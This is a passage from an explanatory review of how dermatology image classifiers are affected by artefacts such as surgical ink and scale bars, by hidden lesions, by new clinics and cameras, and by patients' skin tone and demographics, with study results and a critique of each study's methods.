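Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, and the ink can appear in photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affects a CNN approved as a medical device for the European market. The CNN had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

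The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first unmarked and then marked with gentian violet, a common surgical dye. They made a third set by cropping the photographs closely around the lesions, which removed the marks.

| | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
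| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink caused 41 more false alarms among the same 107 moles. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity are far apart (76.0% to 89.8% without ink, 36.7% to 55.2% with it). Sensitivity also rose, but the increase means little because it reflects only one more detected melanoma.

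AUROC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, leaving most of the ranking intact. A higher threshold would remove some of the extra false alarms if every lesion had ink beside it. But in a clinic that marks only some lesions, an inked mole could score higher than an uninked melanoma, and the experiment's AUROC doesn't include such pairs.

The comparison between inked and uninked photographs is close to ideal, although two photographs of the same mole can differ slightly in angle or pressure. Cropping is a less exact test because it removes surrounding skin as well as ink and makes the lesion fill more of the frame. The cropped photographs produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the uninked photographs, so something other than ink must have raised the scores of some moles, perhaps the surrounding skin or the apparent size of the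 lesion.

Heat maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score, also linked the blue marks to the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of moles, so the CNN learned to associate ink with melanoma. Such a shortcut is plausible, but the experiment tested only how ink affects the trained classifier, not how the classifier learned to respond to it.

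### Scale bars

Many dermoscopes also put a scale bar in the picture to show the size of the lesion. In a later study, Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, one at a time, to images of the same 130 lesions. This is a cleaner method than drawing on skin, because every pixel outside the bar stays the same. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial CNN trained on more than 150,000 images.

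Without a scale bar in the image, the CNN flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas and 13 of the 107 moles as melanoma, a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. None of the six scale bars changed sensitivity significantly, but four reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. The mildest of those four raised the number of false alarms from 13 to 60, and the worst caused the CNN to flag every mole.

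Two of the bars also significantly reduced AUROC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. An AUROC of 0.520 is barely better than guessing, so changing the threshold could not fix the result.

The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the details of a bar's design matter. The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but some designs may have been more common in training, or more common beside melanomas. Both studies used the same 23 melanomas and 107 moles, so the second does not confirm the first on new patients, but it shows that the CNN's problem was not limited to ink.

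### The story about rulers

A similar story about rulers is much better known than either experiment. In the usual version, a network that seemed to recognise skin cancer was really recognising the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious lesions. Physics World tells it about an unnamed network. Posts collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, link it to the 2017 *Nature* paper by Esteva and colleagues. In one, the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the ruler in that paper the classic example of a medical network being fooled.

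The usual source for the claim is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary on two letters about automated diagnosis, not the *Nature* paper. Three of the commentary's five authors, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, had also worked on the 2017 Stanford classifier, so the system in question is most likely that classifier or a closely related one.

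Esteva and colleagues' network is unlikely to have relied on rulers alone. A ruler might help a network separate cancers from harmless lesions, but it could not be enough to sort images into nine disease groups, which this network did about as accurately as two dermatologists. A ruler could quite plausibly have raised the malignancy score, however. The scale-bar study gives better evidence for this kind of effect because it compares the same lesions with and without the bar, but it tested a different classifier.

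### Lesions hidden behind a black box

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues removed the lesion from dermoscopic images. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They prepared four versions of each image and trained separate networks on each version.

| Version | What the network can still see |
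|---|---|
| Whole image | Everything |
| Lesion blacked out | The lesion's outline and the surrounding skin |
| Black box over the lesion | The lesion's approximate size and the surrounding skin |
| Large black box | Mostly the edges of the image |

The large box measured at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, so it usually covered about 70% of the picture. The researchers trained and tested the networks on separate parts of the same collection. They also trained them on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas.

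Performance fell as more of the lesion was hidden, but even with the large box, the networks distinguished melanomas from other lesions much better than chance, both within a collection and across the two. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained a network on completely black images, and its AUROC was 0.50, the level expected by chance. Hiding the lesion made little difference for those that the Atlas lists as hard to diagnose, which suggests that the networks had extracted little useful information from inside those lesions even when they were visible.

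Bissoto and colleagues blame artefacts, such as dark corners, ink, rulers and gel bubbles. They think the edges of the image are unlikely to contain medically meaningful information, because the standard checklists for melanoma use only features of the lesion. But a checklist includes only what doctors have agreed to look for in a lesion, and other things can also predict cancer. Bissoto and colleagues themselves mention that dermatologists also consider the patient's age and the lesion's location.

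Brown spots on the surrounding skin may indicate age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, while hair and the pattern of grooves may indicate the part of the body. A network could use these clues to estimate the risk of melanoma even with the lesion hidden, much as a doctor would expect more melanomas in older patients than in teenagers.

The result across collections fits this explanation at least as well. An artefact peculiar to one clinic would not help a classifier in the Atlas, whereas sun-damaged skin would look similar in both collections. Bissoto and colleagues infer that the two collections share the same artefacts, which is also possible, since dermoscopes everywhere can produce dark corners. Within ISIC, a third explanation is that the edges reveal which clinic supplied the image. Melanomas can be far more common in one source than in another, as in HAM10000,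 so recognising the source would help predict the diagnosis.

The large box also did not hide lesion size completely. When a lesion was too big for the 250-pixel box, the researchers used a bigger one, so any box larger than 250 pixels indicated an unusually large lesion. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, so this clue could account for some of the networks' success.

The comparison with dermatologists is weaker still. Bissoto and colleagues stress that the networks with the large box outperformed 157 German dermatologists, who had an AUROC of 0.67 in an earlier study. But those dermatologists judged 100 other images, from the ISIC archive, with the lesions in full view. The Atlas images are probably much easier to classify, since a seven-point checklist based on features recorded by experts had an AUROC of 0.917 on them. Researchers would have to test networks and doctors on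 the same images to find out whether the networks do better.

The black-box experiment shows that information about the diagnosis is available outside the lesion. It cannot show whether a network trained on whole images uses that information, because the networks in the experiment had nothing else to learn from. Winkler and colleagues added ink to images that showed the whole lesion and tested an already trained classifier on them. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault in a system that doctors might use.

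Bissoto and colleagues also gave networks the whole images together with maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and streaks, but this did not improve the results. Networks given only the maps did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. The researchers suspect that artefacts inflated the results from surrounding skin. The maps also showed where each feature was but not whether it looked normal, which is often what matters for the diagnosis.

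### Generated pairs of images

Experiments with ink, bars and boxes test features that researchers already suspect of influencing a classifier. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, searched for influential features without choosing them in advance. They trained image generators to alter photographs of lesions until a classifier changed its answer, then asked dermatologists what had changed in the images.

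They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford classifier that uses the original training data
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition

For each classifier, one generator worked on dermoscopic images from ISIC and another on clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection taken from online dermatology atlases. If f(x) is the classifier's score for image x, and G(x, s) is the generator's version of x with a target score s, training pushes the generator towards

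f(G(x, s)) ≈ s

G(G(x, s), f(x)) ≈ x

The first line requires the altered image to receive the target score. The second requires that altering it back to its original score restores the original picture, which discourages unnecessary changes. Another network is trained to distinguish the generated images from real photographs, so the generator learns to make them realistic.

An earlier version of the method compared the generated images only with real images that had the target score. This could lead the generator to add features that often accompany a high score without affecting it. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the generated images with real images of every score, so that training did little to push the generator to change anything that did not affect the classifier.

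The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists first rejected images with obvious flaws. They then separately examined pairs made from 100 ISIC images and 92 Fitzpatrick17k images for each of the five classifiers. Without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant, each chose the one more likely to be a melanoma and listed the differences between the two.

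The most common difference, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs, was how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions generally received higher scores, in line with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to other recognised signs of melanoma, such as multiple colours, irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil over the lesion.

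Features of the surrounding skin also changed the scores, but their effects varied between classifiers. Brown spots raised some classifiers' scores and lowered others'. Hair usually lowered the score in dermoscopic images but sometimes raised it in clinical ones. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This could explain only the cases where hair raised the score.

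In clinical images, darker surrounding skin consistently raised the score. The effect was strongest in the competition-style classifier, which had trained only on images of light skin. The generated images cannot show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, because both make skin look darker.

DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding directly. The dermatologists had often noticed a pink tint over the whole image, so the researchers used a standard formula to change the colour balance of all 20,260 ISIC images. Pinker images received lower scores from DeepDerm and higher scores from Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the classification of a lesion near the threshold. A camera's white balance setting can produce a similar tint.

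The colour test leaves the diagnosis unchanged, but the two images in a generated pair may have different diagnoses. A generator that lightens a lesion and evens out its pigment removes real signs of melanoma, so the classifier should lower its score. The pairs therefore show which features affect the score, and doctors have to decide which features should affect it. DeGrave and colleagues call colour balance almost certainly undesirable as a cue, but they are less sure about hair, brown spots and skin texture. Those features may carry real information about age and body site, which also complicates the black-box experiment.

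The number of pairs in which a feature changed also depends on how many photographs the feature could appear in, how easily the generator can alter it and how readily dermatologists notice it, so it does not measure how strongly the feature affects the score. Features that are rare in the original photographs may not appear in the audit at all. For example, DeGrave and colleagues do not describe rulers among the main influences on DeepDerm, but a ruler might still change its score.

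### How often the alterations occur

An altered image shows what happens when a particular change occurs. The effect on a clinic's overall results also depends on how common the change is there. If a share r of a clinic's benign moles have ink beside them, and the CNN responds as it did in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, then

false-alarm rate = r × 54.2% + (1 − r) × 15.9%

The rate is 17.8% with ink beside 5% of the moles, hardly more than without any ink, and 35.1% with ink beside half of them. Winkler and colleagues did not set out to estimate r, because they deliberately marked every lesion.

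The average error on MNIST-C has the same limitation. It gives equal weight to fog, zigzags and moved digits, although a cheque reader may have to process many badly centred digits and no fog. Mu and Gilmer also chose the alterations, and set their strength, so that CNNs would make mistakes. The average is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not predict their error rates on a particular person's handwriting.

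A new dermoscope can alter the lighting, colour balance and scale bar at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. If a tint lowers the scores and a bar raises them, the two may partly cancel out in one classifier and add up in another.

Ink and digitally added scale bars are easy to avoid, and Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping both out of photographs intended for a CNN. A clinic can check how often they still appear by counting them in a sample of its own images. Lighting and skin texture are much harder to measure or control.

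## Skin-lesion classifiers tested on other clinics and cameras

Experiments with altered images isolate one cause of error at a time, while a test at another clinic measures the total loss of accuracy from all the differences between the clinics.

*What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, describes an early test of this kind. Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues took a network that Han and colleagues had trained on nearly 20,000 images and gave it 100 lesions from the ISIC archive. It diagnosed only 29 correctly. The network's reported AUROC was 0.91, and the review infers that it must have been far lower on the ISIC images. But AUROC and the share of correct diagnoses measure different things. A network that mistakes one cancer for another gets the diagnosis wrong but can still rank both cancers above every mole.

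### The 2019 ISIC challenge

A much larger test came from ISIC's 2019 competition, which Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). The organisers supplied 25,331 dermoscopic training images of eight diseases, some from HAM10000 and the rest from a new collection made at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. In the images-only part of the competition, 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms. The test set had 8,238 images, none showing a lesion from the training set.

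The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Across all the algorithms, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

Both collections had supplied training images, so the test was internal for both, and the gap between them does not show a failure to transfer. Much of the gap probably arose because the Barcelona cases were harder. The organisers designed the Barcelona collection to resemble everyday practice, with images of varying quality, whereas HAM10000 was a better-controlled benchmark.

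The Barcelona test images also included diseases absent from training. The median balanced accuracy was 68% on HAM10000, 49% on Barcelona without those diseases, and 42% with them. Most of the drop from 49% to 42% comes from averaging in a ninth class that the algorithms almost always get wrong, which by itself would lower the average to about 44% (49 × 8/9).

The test set contained images from four countries absent from training (Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina), but Combalia and colleagues don't give results by country. They break the results down by source, but don't say which countries the group labelled "external" covers. On average, the top 25 algorithms recognised 75% of the melanomas and 92% of the moles in this group, compared with 70% and 74% in the Barcelona images. If the "external" images are those from the four new countries, the difficulty of the cases mattered more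 than whether a source had supplied training images.

The same breakdown suggests that the algorithms may have used an image's source as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In one HAM10000 source, the top 25 algorithms recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. This source appears to be the Vienna monitoring series, where only 0.6% of the images show melanoma. An algorithm that recognised the source could answer "mole" nearly every time and rarely be wrong. However, every algorithm gave the same wrong answer for every melanoma from this source, which suggests that the test set had very few of them.

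Results broken down by image type are hard to interpret, as those for pen marks show. The top algorithms in the competition recognised 53% of melanomas in images with pen marks and 71% in images without. But when Winkler and colleagues added ink beside lesions, the same lesions tended to receive higher melanoma scores. The competition's marked and unmarked melanomas were different lesions, and doctors may have marked the less obvious ones.

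### Diseases absent from training

The organisers required the algorithms to put any condition missing from their training data into a ninth category. The images in this category showed scars, inflammation such as eczema and psoriasis, infections, harmless growths and normal variations in pigment. On a sample of the test images, the algorithms classified 6% of these cases correctly, compared with 26% for 18 expert dermatologists. The top 25 algorithms classified 11% correctly, about what random guessing among nine categories would give.

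The algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, usually as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is often pink. They classified 44% of the scars, which are also often pink, as basal cell carcinoma, and 31% of the normal variations as melanoma. If doctors had followed these classifications, many patients would have had needless biopsies.

A classifier with a fixed list of classes behaves this way because of how it turns scores into probabilities. The usual formula is

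probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier divides the full probability among the listed diseases even when the image shows something else. For example, if an image of a scar gets a score of 5 for basal cell carcinoma and 1 for each of the other seven diseases, the formula gives basal cell carcinoma a probability of 89%. Scores of −1 and −5 would give the same result, because only the differences between scores matter. The 89% assumes that the image shows one of the eight diseases, which the formula does not check.

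The correction for label shift can't help either, because a disease absent from training has no probability to adjust.

To detect unfamiliar diseases, some teams looked for images whose probabilities were spread evenly over the known classes. This fails when an unfamiliar condition, such as a scar, closely resembles a familiar one. The winning team trained its algorithm on extra images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other harmless changes, but it recognised only 1.6% of the unfamiliar diseases. Training on warts and cysts doesn't necessarily teach an algorithm to recognise scars. The scoring also gave teams little reason to be cautious, because the ninth category, for unfamiliar diseases, counted for only one ninth of the total, and putting doubtful images there risked errors in the other eight. Researchers have since tested other methods for rejecting unfamiliar images.

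### Smartphone photographs in Brazil

*DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on images from sources not used in training. DermAI is a phone app for photographing skin lesions during consultations at a public university hospital in Pernambuco, Brazil. The researchers compared its images with PAD-UFES-20, an older Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs, and DDI, a small collection that covers a wide range of skin tones. They trained five CNN designs and two combinations of them to recognise six conditions. The table shows average accuracy.

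| Trained on | Tested on PAD-UFES-20 | Tested on DermAI | Tested on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | 74.6% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| DermAI | 71.8% | 80.4% | 41.5% |
| Both, with poor PAD-UFES-20 images removed | 85.1% | 85.1% | 57.0% |

Classifiers trained on PAD-UFES-20 were right 16.7% of the time on DDI, no better than picking one of the six conditions at random.

The results for the two Brazilian collections depended on which one was used for training, much like Grother's results for census staff and students. Classifiers trained on DermAI did nearly as well on PAD-UFES-20 as those trained on PAD-UFES-20 itself. When tested on DermAI, however, classifiers trained on PAD-UFES-20 scored 30.6 points below those trained on DermAI. Most of that gap probably comes from the mismatch between training and test images, because classifiers trained on similar images could clearly recognise the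 DermAI ones.

The 80.4% may be too high, however. The DermAI collection has 3,401 images of 200 lesions, or about 17 per lesion, and Bezerra and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the images of a lesion on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the true effect of the mismatch would be smaller.

Both collections consist of phone photographs taken in Brazil, but the patients and phones were different. The app also enforced a standard distance of about 5 cm, rejected blurred pictures and cropped the image around the lesion. Under its guidelines, doctors were not supposed to mark the skin before photographing it. The mix of diseases and the labelling procedure may have differed too. In DermAI, the attending dermatologist supplied the diagnosis, and doctors sent suspicious lesions for biopsy.

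### Four published classifiers at two American centres

Researchers can also choose the patients before anyone knows the diagnoses, which makes it harder to leave out difficult cases. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, reports on 796 patients chosen this way at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic between 2020 and 2023. The researchers photographed 1,290 lesions with a dermoscope and with iPhones and iPads at distances of 15 and 30 cm. The main analysis used the 1,046 lesions that doctors biopsied.

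The researchers tested four existing classifiers at their original thresholds. ADAE won a 2020 melanoma competition, HCI was trained on HAM10000, and ModelDerm was trained on clinical photographs, largely from South Korea. DeepDerm, which DeGrave and colleagues audited, is a reproduction of the 2017 Stanford classifier.

| Classifier | Measure | Original result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | AUROC for melanoma | 0.857 | 0.82 |
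| ModelDerm | AUROC for cancer | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| HCI | Sensitivity for cancer | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| HCI | Specificity for cancer | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepDerm | Accuracy over three broad groups | 72.1% | 43.3% |

ADAE and ModelDerm started with nearly equal AUROCs, but ModelDerm's fell much further. One reason may be that ADAE's original AUROC came from a prospective study of patients, whereas ModelDerm's came from older, stored images. A score from a realistic test should drop less on new data. The two classifiers also had different tasks and used different kinds of image.

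ADAE still ranked lesions well by how likely they were to be melanoma, but its threshold for flagging them no longer worked well. It caught 96.9% of melanomas, but its specificity was only 13.1%, so it also flagged almost nine out of ten other lesions. Some of these false alarms were other cancers, because the test counted only melanoma as a positive. That explains little of the problem, since specificity was still only 17.0% among moles, melanomas and related growths.

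Chiou and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84.2% for HCI over its seven categories, slightly above the original 80.3%. This is probably the average accuracy on seven yes-or-no questions, one for each category, rather than the share of lesions classified correctly. They report an average sensitivity of 43.3% over the categories, and given the number of lesions in each, that share could be at most about 73%. A lesion put in the wrong category produces only two wrong answers out of seven, so an average of 84.2% would mean that HCI classified about 45% of the lesions correctly.

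Case selection probably made the test harder. Every benign lesion in the main analysis had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the dermatologists' first diagnosis was right about cancer only 79.3% of the time. The labels also differed between classifiers. Actinic keratoses, rough patches that can develop into cancer, made up 6% of the biopsied lesions. The researchers counted them as malignant for HCI and DeepDerm but as benign for ADAE and ModelDerm, following each classifier's original definition.

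DeepDerm's result shows that a classifier can fail even at an institution that supplied some of its training images. DeepDerm was trained partly on images from Stanford, and 734 of the 796 test patients came from there. An unfamiliar hospital alone therefore can't explain its drop in performance, although the cameras, years and choice of patients differed.

Comparing different photographs of each lesion gives better evidence about whether the way a picture is taken affects the results. DeepDerm recognised 17% of malignant lesions in photographs taken from 30 cm away, 30% in those taken from 15 cm, and 37% in dermoscopic images. The patients and diagnoses were essentially the same each time, so most of the difference must come from how the pictures were taken. But even 37% is low, so camera distance can't be the whole explanation for DeepDerm's poor performance.

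### Two Russian collections and MILK10k

Kozachok, Seregin and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Classification of Dermoscopic Images of Skin Neoplasms with Controllable Sensitivity*, used a calculation to isolate one cause of failure. They built a cascade in which one network decides whether a lesion is malignant and a second names the type of cancer. For the first step, they compared four network designs, all trained on public dermoscopic images from ISIC. Two of them, ViT-B/16 and Swin-S, are transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another.

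The researchers tested the networks on two Russian collections. They used 472 images, 22 of them malignant, from Melanoscope, which came from a mobile dermoscopy system. The other collection, from Sechenov University in Moscow, had 77 images, 57 of them malignant. The table shows AUROC for distinguishing malignant from benign lesions.

| Network | Internal test | Melanoscope | Sechenov |
|---|---|---|---|
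| ViT-B/16 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.797 |
| Swin-S | 0.966 | 0.951 | 0.891 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.965 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.960 | 0.946 | 0.893 |

A new country and a new camera therefore don't always reduce performance. The Melanoscope result is probably somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers excluded poor-quality images and images whose diagnoses weren't sufficiently verified. The internal scores may also be too high, because the researchers split the ISIC data by image instead of by lesion.

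The networks' predicted probabilities of cancer were also much too low at Sechenov. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency rose from 1.5–3 percentage points on the internal test to 27–39 points. Label shift should cause an error in this direction, because about a fifth of the training lesions were malignant, compared with 74% at Sechenov. By Bayes' rule, this difference multiplies the odds of cancer by (74/26) ÷ (20/80), or about 11, so a lesion with a predicted probability of 20% would have an actual probability of 74%.

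When Kozachok and colleagues made this correction, the gap fell from 27 to 10 points for ConvNeXt-S and from 39 to 18 for ViT-B/16, so the class proportions explain roughly half or more of the calibration error. They can't explain the fall in AUROC or the drop in sensitivity from 71–80% to 53–67%, because label shift alone changes neither.

The researchers attribute the remaining loss to a shift in the images' features. That shift could come from a different camera, but also from different patients or harder cancers, since Sechenov's patients were mostly cancer referrals. The size of the loss is also uncertain because there were only 20 benign lesions.

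The same team's result on MILK10k is weaker evidence about transfer, because the model was trained partly on MILK10k's public images and then tested on unseen lesions from the same collection. The collection pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image of each lesion and, according to *MILK10k* (2025), covers 48 diagnoses. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* groups these into eleven categories, with 5,240 lesions for training and 479 hidden ones for testing. The Russian team entered a single EfficientNetV2-S, not the cascade, and its balanced accuracy was 52.7%.

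The low score is mainly due to poor performance on rare categories. The network recognised 93% of basal cell carcinomas and 67% of melanomas, but only 14% of "other benign" growths and 10% of "other malignant" ones. Its average accuracy over eleven yes-or-no questions was still 93.4%, so that measure can make a classifier look much better than it is.

### Effects of sex and age

Even within one collection, a classifier can work better for some patients than for others, so a change in the mix of patients can change its overall score. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on subsets of the ISIC archive that ranged from no men to only men, keeping equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and a similar spread of ages. In other subsets, they varied age and kept the numbers of men and women equal.

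Networks trained mostly on men did better on men. With equal numbers of men and women, or a moderate majority of women, the basic network did about equally well on both. But the networks did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worse on older ones, even when trained on the same number of images from each age group.

Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and uneven pigment make lesions on older skin harder to judge. They also mention a flaw in the data for the youngest group, where patients with cancer tended to be close to 50 while those with benign lesions ranged across the group's ages. A network could score higher in that group by estimating age from the surrounding skin, without getting better at classifying the lesions themselves.

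The researchers then tested the same networks on PAD-UFES-20 and on DERM7PT, an Italian collection of dermoscopic images drawn from the Interactive Atlas that Bissoto and colleagues used. AUROC fell on both datasets, and fell more on PAD-UFES-20. The networks still performed best on the youngest patients in PAD-UFES-20, but DERM7PT does not record age. Performance differed less between men and women on DERM7PT than in the ISIC tests.

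The larger fall on PAD-UFES-20 could come from the change from dermoscopes to phones or from differences in the lesions. The researchers kept only biopsied lesions from that collection, so its benign cases had probably looked suspicious, whereas DERM7PT is a teaching collection and may be easier. The countries, patients and mix of diseases also differed. To isolate the camera's effect, the researchers recommend photographing the same lesions with dermoscopes, phones and ordinary cameras.

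Other studies disagree on how much a patient's sex matters. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) trained and tested ResNet-50 on images from PAD-UFES-20. Its average AUROC was 0.758 for men and 0.716 for women, and the share of women in the training data made no significant difference. But they tested 50 trained networks on just two sets of 104 patients, so the gap may partly reflect which men and women were in those sets. They also cite an earlier study with a much larger gap (0.91 for men and 0.77 for women) and two that found no significant difference between the sexes.

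Patients' ages can also differ between datasets along with their diseases. *Out-of-Distribution Performance Analysis of Skin Lesion Classifiers for dermoscopic images* took four CNNs trained on public images and tested them on several private collections. The best had an internal AUROC of 0.895. Performance fell markedly on some of the private collections, particularly where both the patients' ages and the mix of diagnoses differed strongly from the training data. Because older patients tend to have different skin diseases from younger ones, this can't show whether age itself was the problem, and the same difficulty arises with skin tone.

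### Whether a better internal score predicts a better external one

Developers usually choose between classifiers by their internal scores. This works for a new clinic only if the classifiers that do better internally also do better there. *Accuracy on the line*, a 2021 paper, reported a strong correlation between internal and external accuracy. On a graph of one against the other, the classifiers tend to lie close to a rising line. External accuracy can be much lower for every classifier, but their ranking stays roughly the same.

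Networks with higher internal accuracy can also have lower external accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on a version of Coloured MNIST, in which colour predicts the label less well in the external test than in training. The negative relationship appeared when some training labels were wrong and the networks had fitted the wrong ones. When the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the errors, external accuracy rose with internal accuracy as usual.

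Skin-lesion data can contain both mistaken diagnoses and shortcuts, so such a reversal is possible there. The DermAI results don't show one, but the correlation between internal and external accuracy varies greatly between training collections. Each correlation below is calculated from the accuracies of the seven classifiers trained on that collection.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
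| DermAI | PAD-UFES-20 | 0.92 |
| DermAI | DDI | 0.33 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | DermAI | 0.21 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | DDI | 0.00 |

With seven classifiers, two of which were combinations of the others, only a correlation above about 0.75 is clearly distinguishable from chance. The strong correlation occurred where the classifiers transferred well. Where their accuracy was close to random guessing, there was little real difference between them for an internal score to predict.

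Internal and external scores can be strongly correlated across a wide range of classifiers, yet the correlation can still be useless for choosing between a few good ones. The four networks that Kozachok and colleagues compared had internal AUROCs between 0.952 and 0.966. EfficientNetV2-S ranked third on the internal test, first at Sechenov and last on Melanoscope.

An internal score can therefore help to rule out poor classifiers, but choosing among the best requires labelled images from the clinic that will use the classifier, with more cancers than small test sets provide. The Melanoscope test had 22 malignant lesions, so the 95% confidence interval for ConvNeXt-S's sensitivity was wide, from 50% to 89%.

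## Studies that compare the effects of skin tone and disease mix

When a classifier is used in a clinic whose patients have darker skin than those in its training images, the diseases usually differ as well. The large public archives consist mostly of images of moles and cancers on light skin, while many primary-care clinics see mainly eczema and infections. A network that fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema may fail because of the skin tone, because its training images included no eczema, or for both reasons.

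A difference in diseases alone can make a classifier more accurate for one skin tone than another. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 80% of moles and 50% of rashes, whatever the patient's skin tone. If moles make up 80% of the light-skinned patients' cases and 30% of the dark-skinned patients' cases, its accuracy is 74% for the first group and 59% for the second. Training it on more pictures of moles on dark skin would not close that gap, but training it on more pictures of rashes might.

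### Biopsied lesions matched across skin types

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to compare skin tones while holding the diseases constant. Their Diverse Dermatology Images dataset (DDI) has 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The researchers began with lesions from patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI. For each, they looked for a lesion with the same diagnosis in a patient with type I or II skin who was of the same sex, within ten years in age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period.

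The matching gave 207 images of dark skin (48 malignant) and 208 of light skin (49 malignant). It did not include the other 241 images, which show skin types III and IV.

The researchers tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a third network that had DeepDerm's architecture but was trained only on HAM10000. The table shows AUROC for distinguishing malignant from benign lesions.

| Classifier | Original test | All of DDI | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
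|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm was no better than guessing. But they also lost much of their accuracy on light skin. DeepDerm's AUROC was 0.27 lower on DDI's light-skinned patients than in its original test, and only another 0.11 lower on its dark-skinned patients. Every benign lesion in DDI had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, which makes the test hard for any skin tone.

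The AUROCs are imprecise because each group has fewer than 50 cancers. Their confidence intervals suggest that only the HAM10000 network's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The three classifiers were also tested on the same images, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The differences in sensitivity are much larger. At its original threshold, DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm flagged 41% and 12%. The HAM10000 network classified nearly every lesion as benign and detected at most 6% of the cancers in either group.

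### Rare cancers and lower scores

Some of the fall in sensitivity on dark skin comes from lower scores overall. DeepDerm's specificity rose from 38% on light skin to 68% on dark skin, so it flagged a smaller share of benign lesions as well as malignant ones. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch more cancers, but at an AUROC of 0.50 it would do no better than flagging lesions at random.

The lower scores are surprising, because darker surrounding skin tended to raise a classifier's score in images that DeGrave and colleagues generated. Pen marks and rulers may be part of the explanation. They were more common in DDI's photographs of light skin, and DeepDerm was wrong more often when they were present, so Daneshjou and colleagues point out that marks cannot explain its poorer performance on dark skin. But if marks raise DeepDerm's scores, as ink did for the classifier that Winkler and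 colleagues tested, they would increase both sensitivity and false alarms on light skin.

The matching also left uncommon cancers unevenly split between the groups. When no light-skinned patient had the same diagnosis, the researchers chose a patient with a related diagnosis, which kept only the number of cancers nearly equal. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. The uncommon types in DDI include Kaposi sarcoma and several skin lymphomas, which the classifiers' training data mostly lacked.

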